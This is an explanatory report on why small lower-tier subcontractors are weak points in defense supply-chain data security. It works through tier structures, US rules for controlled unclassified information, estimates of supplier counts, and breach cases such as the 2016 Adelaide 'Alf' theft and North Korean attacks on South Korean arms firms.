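# Lower-tier subcontractors as the weak point in defense supply-chain security

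## How defense work and its data pass from prime contractors to small suppliers

The defense industrial base is the companies that design, make and maintain military systems, parts and services. In the United States, they work for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. When the Pentagon buys an aircraft or a missile, it signs a contract with one large company, such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, called the prime contractor. The prime builds some of the product and orders the rest from subcontractors, which place orders with their own suppliers. The design data for each piece is passed down with the work. Much of this data is sensitive but unclassified, and a lot of it is stored on the ordinary office networks of small firms, where hacking groups that work for or with governments have tried to find it. Companies that develop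 artificial intelligence also depend on outside suppliers, some of which hold things worth stealing.

*Defense Industrial Base* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sorts defense companies into prime contractors, major subcontractors and lower tiers, which supply parts, electronic components and raw materials. Officials number the tiers downward from the prime, so a first-tier supplier sells to the prime, a second-tier supplier sells to a first-tier one, and so on. The average Pentagon supply chain has five to six tiers, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank. A lower-tier subcontractor is any supplier two or more contracts below the government, and the government often does not know its name.

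### One bracket and the firms that make it

Suppose the Pentagon orders a fighter aircraft in which a machined metal bracket holds the hinge of a weapons-bay door. Real programs split the work in many ways, but the data each firm needs depends on its job.

The Pentagon's program office sets the requirements for an aircraft, including its speed, its range and the conditions in which a door has to open. The prime contractor turns those requirements into a design. It holds the model of the whole aircraft, the calculations of the forces on every joint, and the results of ground and flight tests. It orders the door from a first-tier supplier, which does not need the radar or engine drawings but does need the outline of the opening, the attachment points, and the loads and vibration that the door will undergo. The supplier tests its own design against those figures and keeps the results. It buys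 the hinge mechanism from a second-tier firm and sends that firm the assembly drawing, the space available and the number of times the hinge must open without failing.

The hinge maker then subcontracts the bracket to a third-tier machine shop. The shop receives a drawing or three-dimensional model with every dimension on it, the alloy and its heat treatment, the surface finish, and the tolerances, which are the allowed deviations from the drawing. A bolt hole, for example, may have to be within a few hundredths of a millimeter of its specified position. The shop uses this information to program its cutting machine, then measures the first finished piece against each dimension and files a report. Finally, a fourth-tier firm plates the bracket, for which it needs to know the alloy, the surfaces to coat and the thickness of the coating.

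The data becomes narrower but more exact as it passes down the chain. The machine shop may not know which aircraft the bracket is for if the hinge maker has taken the name off the drawing, but it needs the complete drawing of the bracket to make it. A foreign engineer would learn little from one bracket, but a shop that works for several customers collects drawings from all of them. The bracket drawing is also on the networks of the shop, the hinge maker, and probably the door maker and the prime, so a thief could steal it from any of them.

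### What the government protects, and how strictly

American rules sort the information in a defense supply chain by sensitivity. Information is classified if the government judges that its release would damage national security. Only companies the government has approved, called cleared contractors, may handle it. The Department of Defense (2024) put their number at about 12,000 in 2022.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires or permits an agency to restrict its handling. It includes many technical drawings with a military use. Federal contract information is the least restricted category. The Department of War's *About CMMC* defines it as information "not intended for public release" that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract. Simple transactional information,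 such as payment details, does not count. CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors meet its security requirements. There are 15 requirements for federal contract information and 110 for CUI.

On the bracket job, the delivery schedule would be contract information and the dimensioned drawing would normally be CUI. Measurements of how the closed door reflects radar would probably be classified, and the shop would never see them. Most machine shops have no clearance, so program offices and primes have good reason to keep classified facts out of manufacturing drawings. The drawing still has enough detail to make the part. *Unclassified and Secure*, a RAND Corporation study (Gonzales, Harting and colleagues, 2020), recounts that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said at a 2013 Senate hearing that he thought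 classified technical data was well protected but was less confident about sensitive design data on contractors' unclassified networks.

Most small firms may not hold CUI. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that wrote CMMC into contracts, officials forecast that 62 percent of companies under the rule would need only the level meant for contract information. That would leave roughly 87,000 small firms with CUI. The forecast is weak evidence about small firms because officials applied the same percentages to small and large companies. It may also understate how many firms will hold CUI. Feder, Grilli and colleagues, in *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, expect program offices to use the CUI marking often and so push more contractors to the stricter level.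 A firm that mows the grass on a base and a firm that mills brackets can both be small suppliers, but only the bracket shop has to hold CUI to do its work. CUI is most of what the government has entrusted to such shops that a foreign military would want.

### Secrets that start at the bottom

Suppliers also have valuable knowledge of their own. The machine shop may have worked out over years how to clamp and cut a thin metal wall without warping it, and the plating firm may have a recipe that no competitor can match. Gonzales and colleagues point out that many subcontractors are in business because of such trade secrets, while the Pentagon's security clause is written for CUI that the prime passes down. The prime must withhold CUI from a supplier that does not comply, but it cannot withhold knowledge that the supplier created, so the supplier's own methods remain unprotected.

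The rules protect those methods only if they count as CUI. Gonzales and colleagues include trade secrets and advanced technology in CUI even where a company owns them, and note that the information may then exist only on the company's unclassified network, protected by whatever defenses the company has. The federal definition, set out in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), is narrower because it excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither received from an agency nor created for one. Under that definition, a cutting method that the shop devised for its commercial customers is not CUI. The same method may become CUI if the shop writes it into a process plan for a Pentagon job, although an attacker who copied the file would get the same information in either case.

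### How many firms there are

Nobody has a full count of the companies in the defense industrial base. Published totals are estimates, and they differ mainly because they count different things.

The most common estimate of the defense supplier base is 200,000 companies or slightly more. GAO takes this figure from the Pentagon, and it covers suppliers worldwide that help produce weapon systems and noncombat goods such as batteries. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the base, according to GAO's 2026 report. Most of the 200,000 must be subcontractors, because an average of only 32,756 companies won Pentagon awards above the threshold for very small purchases in fiscal years 2022 to 2024.

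That smaller number is the starting point for the largest total in circulation, the 337,968 entities (229,818 of them small) that the Department of Defense expects its certification rule to cover. Officials took the 32,756 winners and subtracted 4,592 that they assumed sold only off-the-shelf goods, which the rule exempts. That left 28,164. They assumed two bidders for each award, which made 56,328, and five subcontractors behind each bidder, which multiplied the total by six:

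28,164 × 2 × 6 = 337,968

The number of subcontractors in this total is therefore an assumption. Half of the total represents losing bidders and their suppliers, and a shop that supplies five bidders would be counted five times, although the rule uses the term "unique entities". With the losing bidders left out and the off-the-shelf sellers added back, the same calculation gives 196,536, close to the usual figure of 200,000. The match may be a coincidence, since the figure of five subcontractors per bid is based on officials' judgment.

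The narrower figure of 80,000 is the Department of Defense's 2024 estimate of the most contractors that could have to report cyber incidents because their contracts contain the Pentagon's security clause. It includes 12,000 cleared contractors and an estimated 68,000 others. The number of firms with protected data could be lower, because the clause does not prove that the Pentagon or a prime ever shared any. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, a trade press report from March 2026, also gives a figure of about 80,000, but for contractors that need certification at the second CMMC level. These companies must show that their security is adequate, whether or not anyone has broken in.

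These totals give little indication of the firms' sizes, which Gonzales and colleagues tried to estimate. They found 63 companies with more than $500 million in Pentagon revenue in fiscal year 2018, and assumed that defense suppliers have the same mix of large, medium and small firms as American businesses overall. They estimated that there were about 203 medium firms, with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and about 71,820 small firms with less than that, for a total of about 72,000 firms of all sizes. They acknowledge that others put the total nearer 100,000.

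The study's method is rough because it relies on data for the whole American economy, including restaurants and dental practices, which may not resemble makers of aircraft parts. It also measures the top group by Pentagon revenue but takes its proportions from total revenue, so Microsoft, with about $400 million from the Pentagon, oddly appears as a medium-sized defense firm. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. The overall pattern of a few dozen very large companies and tens of thousands of small ones is much more reliable, and it agrees with the large share of small firms in the other estimates. Small firms across the whole economy average 11 full-time employees in the study's data, but defense suppliers can be bigger. One of the study's examples, the antenna company First RF, had about 100 people and $24 million in revenue.

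### Why nobody can name the third tier

The Pentagon says it does not track subcontractors because it lacks privity, a direct contractual relationship, with them. It can impose a duty on them only by putting it in the prime's contract and requiring each company to pass it on to its own suppliers, a practice known as flow-down. Primes have a similar problem one tier lower, since a prime that buys a door has a contract with the door maker, but the door maker chooses who makes the hinge. CNAS reports that the Pentagon loses visibility beyond the second tier and that primes generally lack it beyond their direct suppliers. A 2026 George Mason University commentary, *Our Government Contracting Industrial Base Is on the Front Lines*, likewise finds that even large integrators cannot see enough of their own supply chains, and that the problem gets worse further down.

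Suppliers also have reasons not to disclose whom they buy from. If the hinge maker names its machine shop, the door maker may go to the shop directly. Gonzales and colleagues found that many primes and smaller suppliers treat the makeup of their supply chains as proprietary, and that an intermediate company may hide the source of a critical technology from the prime for competitive reasons. As a result, some small firms may not know that they are part of a Pentagon supply chain, and so have no particular reason to expect a foreign intelligence service on their networks.

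The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, asked 63 suppliers about their own sources. Of these, 37 agreed to answer, 22 refused or did not respond, and four were still deciding. Only five had given complete answers by the time GAO reported in 2025. Those that refused cited the extra work, their limited resources, the secrecy of their business information and the lack of any contract requiring them to answer. Suppliers also have a reason not to disclose a foreign part in their supply chain, because reporting it may halt production.

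The F-35 fighter shows how little the Pentagon knows about its lower-tier suppliers. In 2020 the Pentagon began a project to trace the aircraft's suppliers, which it later extended to about 40,000 parts. By April 2025 it knew the country of origin for first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of those parts, but officials estimated that they had such information for less than 10 percent of all the suppliers of components and raw materials. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, reported in 2023 and 2024 that magnets on some of the aircraft came from China. According to GAO, the Pentagon might not have known this without Lockheed's disclosure. GAO was studying dependence on foreign parts rather than data theft, but the same gap affects data security because the Pentagon cannot warn or inspect a machine shop that it cannot identify.

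Ammunition is an exception. The Army knows much more about who makes its shells because the Pentagon develops the designs and owns the rights to the data. For other supplies, officials disagree about how much it would cost to collect supplier information. Some told GAO that suppliers already keep it in their inventory software and could provide it cheaply. Other officials, and industry representatives, expected large price increases if prime contractors had to collect it from every tier. GAO recommended testing contract requirements to provide the information, and the Pentagon agreed.

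The requirement could be lighter for data security, since the government would need to know who holds CUI but not the source of every part. Gonzales and colleagues propose that each company tell the Pentagon directly whether it holds CUI and whether its immediate subcontractors do. The Pentagon would then have at least two reports about the bracket shop, one from the shop and one from the hinge maker, and the prime would not have to learn the shop's name.

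## The theft from a 50-person Australian aerospace firm

In July 2016 a hacker broke into the network of an aerospace engineering firm in Adelaide, Australia, and then copied about 30 gigabytes of data on American and Australian weapons programs. The firm had about 50 employees and was four subcontracts below the prime contractors. Most of the public details come from Mitchell Clarke, an incident response manager at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. He described the investigation at a Sydney conference in October 2017 without naming the firm.

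### From the break-in to the clean-up

The break-in took little skill. The firm's IT helpdesk portal was open to the internet and ran software with an unpatched, year-old flaw. The firm had no regular patching and used one administrator password on all its servers, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* (2017), a reprint of the ZDNet article that broke the story. The intruder may not have needed the flaw, because some other internet-facing services still had their default passwords, "admin" and "guest".

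One person ran all of the firm's IT and had been in the job for nine months. iTnews, an Australian technology news site, counts those nine months back from Clarke's talk, which would mean the firm hired that person after the theft. Turnover was high, so the predecessor may not have been there long either. Clarke called the arrangement "sloppy admin" but did not blame the employee, since nobody could have secured the whole network alone.

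After taking over the helpdesk server, the intruder could control the firm's other Windows machines because they all shared an administrator password. The intruder logged on to nearly every server and read the email of the chief engineer, the finance officer and a contracting engineer, and began copying data about two weeks after the break-in. The server that managed the firm's logins crashed nine hours after the intruder collected passwords from it. Nobody at the firm seems to have recognized the crash as a sign of trouble, and the record it left helped investigators only months later.

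Clarke said that a "partner organization" knew about the activity in July but took until the start of November to complete the legal and regulatory steps needed to tell the Australian government. Christopher Pyne, then the minister for defence industry, said the tip came from a prime contractor, as reported in iTnews' *Defence contractor did not lose classified info*. If both men are right, a large defense company knew about the intruder for more than three months while the 50-person firm did not. A warning in July might have reached the firm at about the time the copying started.

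Investigators from ASD and CERT Australia, the government's cyber emergency team for businesses, went to the firm the day after the tip, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *ASD Case Study highlights serious gaps in cybersecurity by defence contractors*. The staff did not believe them, as they had no credentials. When the firm called both organizations' hotlines, the operators had not heard of the visit and warned that it was a scam. The firm was right to be suspicious, since strangers who arrive unannounced and ask for server access are often thieves. The firm also had no contract with the government and dealt only with the company one step above it. The investigators eventually persuaded the staff and left with hard drives of old backups.

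They did not remove the intruder immediately. Clarke's team advises victims to change nothing during an investigation, because an intruder who notices may hide the evidence or find another way in. According to The New Daily's *Hacker codenamed ‘Alf’ stole data from defence subcontractor* (2017), repairs began in December. The firm had to take almost its entire network offline to make them, and ASD kept watching afterward in case it had missed something.

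Published accounts disagree about how long the intruder had access. *Just One of 734* (Abbott, 2017), a law firm's summary, gives about four months, while *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen* (Westbrook, 2017), a Reuters report, gives five. The two may use different end dates, since the tip came about three and a half months after the break-in and the repairs came about five months after it.

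The 30-gigabyte figure is more reliable than most estimates of this kind because investigators were lucky enough to find the command used to pack the files. It was still in the memory of a server that had been running ever since and did little else. The partner organization had seen 8 gigabytes of encrypted data leave the network but could not tell what was in it. The command showed that the data was a compressed copy of a 30-gigabyte folder in the firm's engineering document store. Clarke said investigators often finish a case without knowing what was stolen, or whether anything was. Other small suppliers may have lost as much without being able to tell.

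### Unclassified, but export-controlled

The folder held information on the F-35 fighter, the C-130 transport and the P-8 Poseidon, which patrols the sea and hunts submarines. It also covered several Australian navy ships and the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Clarke did not name the ships, but Abbott lists the Collins-class submarines and the warships *Canberra* and *Adelaide*. One file was a diagram of a new navy ship, detailed enough to show that the captain's chair was one meter from the navigator's. A supplier four tiers down can evidently receive much more than the drawing of a single part.

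Some of the data came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons and the knowledge needed to make them. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers information required to design, produce, operate or repair a defense article, including blueprints, drawings and plans. The rules apply whether or not the data is classified, and *22 CFR Part 125*, as reproduced by Lexaris, has separate licensing sections for exports of unclassified and classified technical data. An unclassified drawing can therefore still be sensitive enough to need permission before it is sent abroad. The drawing of the weapons-bay bracket would probably fall into this category.

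Export controls restricted who could have the files but did little to protect them once they reached Adelaide, and hardly anyone checked how the recipient stored them. The firm had been through ITAR vetting, but Clarke said the application was usually two or three pages long and included only basic questions about security.

The Australian government disclosed the theft on October 10, 2017, about 15 months after the break-in, in a short case study in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *2017 Threat Report* (2017). The *2017 Threat Report* identified the victim only as a small company with links to national security projects. Clarke gave the talk the next day, and officials then gave very different impressions of how bad the theft was. Clarke called the compromise "extensive and extreme". Pyne called the theft very serious but said the thief had taken "commercial data, not military data"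 and, in SecurityWeek's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Data Stolen in Australia Defence Hack*, that it was not dangerous in military terms.

Much of this disagreement arose because Clarke was describing how far the intruder had got and how much data had left the network, while Pyne was describing the legal status of the files. Nobody has disputed that the files were unclassified. The F-35 program office in the United States likewise said, in Insinna's *F-35 data stolen in Australian hack* (2017), that the breach had exposed no classified information about the aircraft. Breaking Defense's *‘No Classified F-35 Info’ Stolen* (2017) pointed out that this answer left open whether sensitive unclassified data was lost, and that such data could still be useful to an adversary.

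Poor coordination probably made things worse. Internal emails in BuzzFeed News' *Defence's Joint Strike Fighter Team Caught Unaware By Alf* show that the defense department's F-35 division did not know Clarke would mention the aircraft and urgently wanted a recording, although ASD's director had approved the talk. ("Alf" was ASD's name for the attacker, after a character in an Australian soap opera.)

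Pyne's phrase "not military data" is hard to defend. Clarke said most of the stolen data was defense-related, and anything that meets the ITAR definition is information for making or operating weapons. Some of the press overstated the files' sensitivity. SBS News' *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen* gave them a classification they never had. Stilgherrian (2017), the freelance journalist who wrote the ZDNet article, thought the theft was "a pretty ordinary event" that became world news because it combined a mystery hacker with a controversial aircraft. Outsiders cannot judge how much the files would help a foreign military because the government has not described them in detail.

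Officials and critics also disagreed about who should have prevented the theft. Pyne said it was a "stretch" to blame the federal government for a small company's lax security. Andrew Davies of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, replied in the Bendigo Advertiser's *Massive Alf military data breach prompts demands to reveal state hackers* that the government was ultimately responsible for setting standards and accrediting firms. The Strategist's *Outsourcing accountability?* (2017), a commentary on the institute's website, adds that Australian policy makes the head of the defense department accountable for security even when contractors do the work, and that governments tend to keep the savings from outsourcing but neglect supervision. Clarke suggested that contracts should specify which security controls a firm must have. By April 2018, the law firm Corrs (2018) was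 advising companies that they would need at least four basic security measures to be eligible for Australian defense work.

### An attacker nobody has named

No government has publicly identified the attacker. According to iTnews' account of the talk, investigators believed it was a nation-state group or an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays in a network for a long time and usually works for a government. Clarke told the conference that the slow and deliberate choice of target suggested a state, but David Wroe, who reported the talk for an Australian newspaper, understood him to have left open the possibility of a criminal group.

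The technical evidence of who was responsible is thin. The intruder used China Chopper, a small program for remotely controlling a hacked web server. It is popular with Chinese hackers, but anyone can use it, and someone who wanted to blame China would have good reason to choose it. Pyne said in Cyber Daily's *Defence responds to cyber attack incident* (2017) that the culprit could be a state, a non-state group or someone working for another company. He also hinted that the government might know more than it would admit, because it does not tell hackers what it has learned about them. According to InnovationAus' *No charges laid for cyber attacks* (2017), none of the serious incidents authorities had handled that year had led to charges.

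### Why a thief would choose the small firm

Lockheed Martin holds F-35 data, but it has a large security staff and expects to be a target. The Adelaide firm also had some F-35 data and relied on one employee to protect it. A stolen drawing is equally useful from either company, so an attacker has reason to choose the easier break-in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise reported that attackers target defense contractors to get information that would be difficult to take from better-protected government networks. It had seen fewer major compromises of government networks and expected attackers to look for easier targets as security on those networks improved.

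A small firm is also slower to notice an intruder. The Adelaide firm learned of its intruder from the government, which had learned of it from another company. Larger businesses also commonly learn of intrusions from outsiders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre itself detected 42 percent of the industry incidents it responded to, and the companies reported the other 58 percent. Those figures cover firms of all sizes and exclude undetected intrusions. Slow detection gives a spy time to steal later versions of a design as well.

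Attackers can also use a supplier to reach its customers. A supplier exchanges files and email with the company above it, and may have an account on that company's systems. In early 2017, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, attackers installed malicious software on a construction services company's network through an account the company had created for its IT provider. In other cases the centre handled, criminals took over contractors' systems and then sent fraudulent messages to small businesses that trusted those contractors. Whoever read the chief engineer's email in Adelaide would have learned which customers to write to and what they were expecting. There is no public evidence that this intruder went on to attack a customer, so the case is much better evidence of data theft from suppliers than of attacks on customers through them.

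The mix of programs on the firm's network may have been the biggest attraction. Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 and the C-130, while Boeing makes the P-8 and the guided-bomb kit. To get files on all four from the primes, an attacker would have had to break into two of the world's largest defense companies, and then find files on the Australian ships elsewhere. The small firm kept its files on all these programs in one document store. As far as is publicly known, it did not have the complete design of any of the aircraft, so the attacker got partial information on several programs instead of fuller information on one.

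All this assumes that the attacker chose the firm for the data it held, but the attacker may have found it by accident. Hackers of every kind scan the internet for machines with known flaws, and one of them could have found the helpdesk portal first and the fighter data afterward. Clarke, who saw the evidence, thought the choice was deliberate, but the published details are consistent with either explanation. Determining whether state attackers generally prefer small suppliers would require studying more thefts.

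### How the risk adds up across copies

Even an attacker with no preference for small firms would often end up with their data, simply because there are so many of them. The following example is illustrative and its percentages are invented. Suppose that a prime contractor and 20 suppliers all hold the same file. Each year the prime has a 2 percent chance of a break-in that exposes the file, and each supplier has a 10 percent chance. The file stays safe only if all 21 companies escape. If the break-ins are independent of one another, the chance of that is 0.98 for the prime multiplied by 0.9 for each of the 20 suppliers. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

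1 − 0.98 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

That is 88 percent a year, although no single company has a risk above 10 percent. The same formula gives the effect of different improvements.

| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 88.1% |
| Halve the prime's risk, to 1% | 88.0% |
| Halve each supplier's risk, to 5% | 64.9% |
| Halve the number of suppliers with the file, to 10 | 65.8% |
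| Halve both the suppliers' risk and their number | 41.3% |

Better security at the prime barely changes the result. Even a prime that nobody could break into would leave the total risk at 87.8 percent. Halving the suppliers' risk helps about as much as halving their number, but it requires 20 small firms to improve their security. To halve the number, the companies that send out the file can stop sending it to ten of the suppliers, if those ten can do their jobs without it. Neither step alone makes the file safe. If all 20 suppliers still held it, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.4 percent, a fifth of the prime's, to bring the total down to 10 percent, and a firm with one IT employee seems very unlikely to manage that.

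The assumption of independence is doubtful because suppliers often run the same software or hire the same IT company, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. If their average risk stays at 10 percent, thefts then cluster in some years, and more years have none. In the extreme case, where all 20 suppliers are always robbed together or not at all, the chance of at least one theft falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or about 12 percent. A determined attacker raises the chance by trying one supplier after another until a break-in succeeds, which also reduces the benefit of securing only some of them. The Strategist's commentary on the Adelaide case suggests that better defenses at the firm would probably have sent the attacker to a softer target, and if that target had the same file, those defenses would not have protected the data.

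The assumption that every supplier has a full copy overstates the danger. The machine shop in the bracket example has one drawing, and only the prime has the design for the whole aircraft. If each of the 20 suppliers instead holds a different twentieth of the design, the average yearly loss through the suppliers is 20 × 0.10 × 1/20, or 10 percent of the design, compared with 2 percent through the prime. The suppliers still account for most of the loss, but security at the prime now matters more, because halving its risk removes about a twelfth of the total. This estimate probably still understates the prime's importance, because the prime also holds the test results and the calculations that explain how the parts work together.

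## Do state attackers single out small suppliers? South Korea and other cases

The Adelaide firm was easy to break into and slow to notice the intrusion, but one theft is not enough to establish that state attackers prefer small suppliers. That claim could mean that attackers try small firms more often than large ones, that they try both equally often but get into small firms more easily, or that they stay longer in small firms because nobody there is watching. The right defense depends on which of these is true. For example, a firm that mainly struggles to detect intrusions quickly needs someone to watch its network.

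South Korea has unusually useful public evidence on this question because its police investigated about ten thefts together, and its arms procurement agency counts leaks at defense companies separately from leaks at their subcontractors.

### Three North Korean groups and about ten firms

In April 2024 South Korean police announced that three North Korean hacking groups, Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky, had stolen technical data from the country's defense firms. The Korea Times' *3 NK hacking groups execute concerted attack on 10 S. Korean defense* (2024) reports about ten victims over a year and a half. The National Police Agency's press release, *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (2024), describes one case for each group.

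Lazarus attacked one defense company directly. The company kept its internal network separate from the one connected to the internet, but had left a link between them open for testing. From November 2022, the group used that link to reach the internal network and copied data from six computers there to a cloud server abroad.

Andariel reached a defense subcontractor through a company that remotely maintained servers for the subcontractor and other firms. Some of the maintenance company's employees used the same password for their private email and work accounts, so the group could use the password from one to get into the other. From about October 2022, the group installed malware on the subcontractor's servers and stole the defense data stored there.

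Kimsuky attacked a different subcontractor directly. The company's email server let outsiders download large attachments without logging in, and the group took technical data this way between April and July 2023.

Subcontractors therefore lost the data in two of the three cases, but this is weak evidence of how often the groups targeted subcontractors, because the police chose one example per group and did not say how many of the other victims were subcontractors. Asia Economy's *About 10 Defense Companies Hacked* reports that the groups mainly entered defense companies directly but also approached subcontractors. Daum News' *South Korean defense companies hacked by North* also describes manufacturers as the primary targets. An investigator told Asia Economy that the targets had widened to include subcontractors and maintenance companies, which suggests that the hackers had previously concentrated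 on larger companies.

The police also described a two-step method: hackers stole a defense company's server login from a less secure subcontractor, then used it to enter the company's server. None of the three examples in the press release clearly follows that pattern. Daum News reported that Andariel entered a defense company's server with information stolen from a subcontractor, but the police said the infected servers belonged to the subcontractor. As in the Adelaide case, there is little evidence that the attackers moved from a supplier's systems into those of its customers.

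Press accounts give different numbers. According to Asia Economy, the hackers breached about ten of South Korea's 83 defense companies. KED Global's *N.Korean hackers attack South's arms makers for tech data* (2024) reports that they attacked all 83 and that none of the companies knew. The police said only that some victims had been unaware until officers contacted them. Even "ten out of 83" is probably not a true rate, because subcontractors seem to be counted in the ten but not in the 83.

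The ten companies are also only those that the police could find. The police identified the groups from internet addresses, malicious software and the way the attackers had set up relay servers. They could not establish how long the thefts had gone on or how much was taken, because communication logs had expired and the thieves had deleted traces. Police in Seoul had already reported a set of thefts in December 2023, in which Lazarus took information on anti-aircraft systems from several companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean defense industry* (2023). Some of those companies may be among the ten.

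### Leaks at defense companies and at their subcontractors

The arms procurement agency's figures cover a longer period. Lawmaker Lim Jong-deuk obtained them, and The Korea Herald published them in *South Korean defense companies lacking cyber security workforce* (2024).

| Year | Leaks at subcontractors, all causes | Leaks at defense companies from cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 16 | 5 |
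| 2022 | 12 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024, January to August | 19 | 14 |
| Total | 56 | 29 |

Cyberattacks caused 37 of the 56 leaks at subcontractors, compared with 29 leaks at defense companies. But there are almost certainly far more subcontractors. If all 29 thefts happened at the 83 defense companies, the rate was about 0.35 per company. Subcontractors would have the same rate only if there were about 106 of them. If there were 1,000, an invented but more plausible number, their rate would be about 0.04, roughly a tenth of the defense companies' rate.

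These figures cover only reported leaks, and the government regularly surveys security at defense companies but not at their subcontractors. In the example with 1,000 subcontractors, the two rates would match if subcontractors had suffered about 349 thefts and nine in ten had gone uncounted. An undercount that large is conceivable, because these firms may not notice a theft and nobody inspects them. The figures show that subcontractors account for a large share of known thefts, but not that the average subcontractor is at greater risk than the average large company.

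The jump in 2024 is hard to interpret too. teiss' *More than 9200 hacking attempts target South Korean military in six months* gives 16 cyberattacks on defense firms in 2024, after four in 2023, two in 2022 and five in 2021. But officials from the police, the procurement agency and the intelligence service jointly inspected defense firms in January and February 2024, and they may have found thefts from earlier years. The figures for 2021 to 2023 match those for defense companies in the table, so the series apparently leaves out subcontractors, and with them more than half of the known thefts.

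### RSA and Lockheed Martin in 2011

Attackers sometimes use a supplier to reach a prime contractor, and the best-known case involved a large supplier. In March 2011 RSA, a security company owned by the data-storage group EMC, announced that intruders had stolen information about its SecurID login tokens. A token is a small device that displays a new number about once a minute. An employee types the number along with a password, and the employer's server checks it by computing the same number from a secret stored for that token. A thief who had the secrets and knew which employee carried which token could compute the numbers without the device. RSA did not disclose exactly what it had lost.

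The intruders got in by emailing an infected spreadsheet to a few RSA employees. In May Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its own network. It said it had noticed the attack almost immediately and had lost no customer, program or employee data. In June RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, confirmed in an open letter that the attackers had used information from the March theft against Lockheed. Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a Senate committee in 2012 that China was responsible for the theft at RSA.

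RSA was worth attacking because so many other organizations relied on its tokens to decide whom to let in. It was neither small nor short of security staff. The South Korean maintenance company offered similar access on a much smaller scale, since its account information opened the servers of more than one firm. In both cases the attackers gained access to customers, and the supplier's size mattered little. The attackers who breached RSA were targeting Lockheed despite its large security staff, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that state attackers leave primes alone.

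### American warnings about Russia and China

In the joint warning *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the NSA also reported that Russian state hackers had regularly targeted both large and small cleared contractors between January 2020 and February 2022. The compromised companies supported the Army, Air Force, Navy, Space Force and intelligence programs, according to Security Today's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Issues Advisory Regarding Possible Russian Cyberattacks* (2022).

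The hackers got unclassified information, some of which was export-controlled or belonged to the companies. *CISA-FBI-NSA alert warns of long-running Russian campaign targeting defense contractor data* (Mitchell, 2022) quotes the agencies' view that it gave "significant insight" into development and deployment timelines for American weapons, as well as vehicle specifications and communications plans. The agencies' first recommendations were ordinary: a second login step, strong passwords, better logging, and software that watches individual computers for intruders. Many of the victims, whatever their size, probably lacked at least some of these.

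The warning is good evidence that Russian hackers did not restrict themselves to small firms. But it covers only cleared contractors, so we can learn little from it about the lower tiers. Even a hundred break-ins at machine shops without clearances would have been outside its scope.

Gonzales and colleagues rely on officials' statements for the thefts from Navy contractors that became public in 2018. The Navy secretary said that attempts to steal critical information were becoming more severe and sophisticated. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, described the security of contractors' and subcontractors' systems as a matter of "trust and hope". According to the study, Bossert also said that subcontractors across the military were behind on security and frequently suffered breaches. The quoted statements do not specify how often breaches occurred or how large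 the victims were.

Gonzales and colleagues add that China has attacked universities that do research for the Pentagon, and these universities are not small businesses. They attribute the thefts to the weaker protection of unclassified networks, but prime contractors also have such networks and keep much more data on them than small suppliers do.

### Threat reports from 2025 and 2026

More recent reporting suggests that attackers choose companies by what they make. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* describes sustained attacks by state groups and criminals. According to Google's summary of the findings, *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*, state-sponsored groups are targeting American and European defense suppliers, with a focus on drones and other new technology, and China runs more campaigns against the sector than any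 other country. Page (2026) also reports that spies are increasingly interested in firms that develop new defense technologies. Some of those firms are small, but attackers who want drone designs have to target the companies that design drones, whatever their size.

North Korea has the clearest reason to choose targets by what they make. In July 2024, NSA (2024) and other agencies warned of a North Korean espionage campaign meant to advance the country's military and nuclear programs. A government with those goals will care more about which firm has missile data than about how many people work there.

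According to Kovacs, the Google report also found that attackers were shifting toward getting in through hiring processes, employees' personal email and devices, and network equipment that nobody monitors. These methods avoid the defenses that large companies spend the most on. An engineer at a prime contractor has a personal email account, just as a machine shop owner does, so a large security department may be less of an advantage against these methods.

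CybersecAsia's *Defense industrial bases face evolving cyber threats in 2026* (2026) notes that the trends come from Google's internal metrics, which limits what these findings can show. A security company learns most about the networks it protects or investigates, and a 15-person plating shop is unlikely to be a customer. The statement about China is based on a count of campaigns, and one campaign may hit a single company or a hundred. Google also found that manufacturing has for years been the most targeted sector for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Ransomware is a serious danger for suppliers, but this finding is little evidence of where states look for weapons data.

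The opinion piece *K 방산에 사이버공격 급증…한국군은 안녕한가* (Yang, 2025) cites 14,419 cyberattacks on South Korea's armed forces in 2024 and 12,368 in the first eight months of 2025. The 2024 total for the military is about 900 times the 16 cases at defense firms that year, presumably because it includes failed attempts. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much more attractive the military is to hackers than defense firms are.

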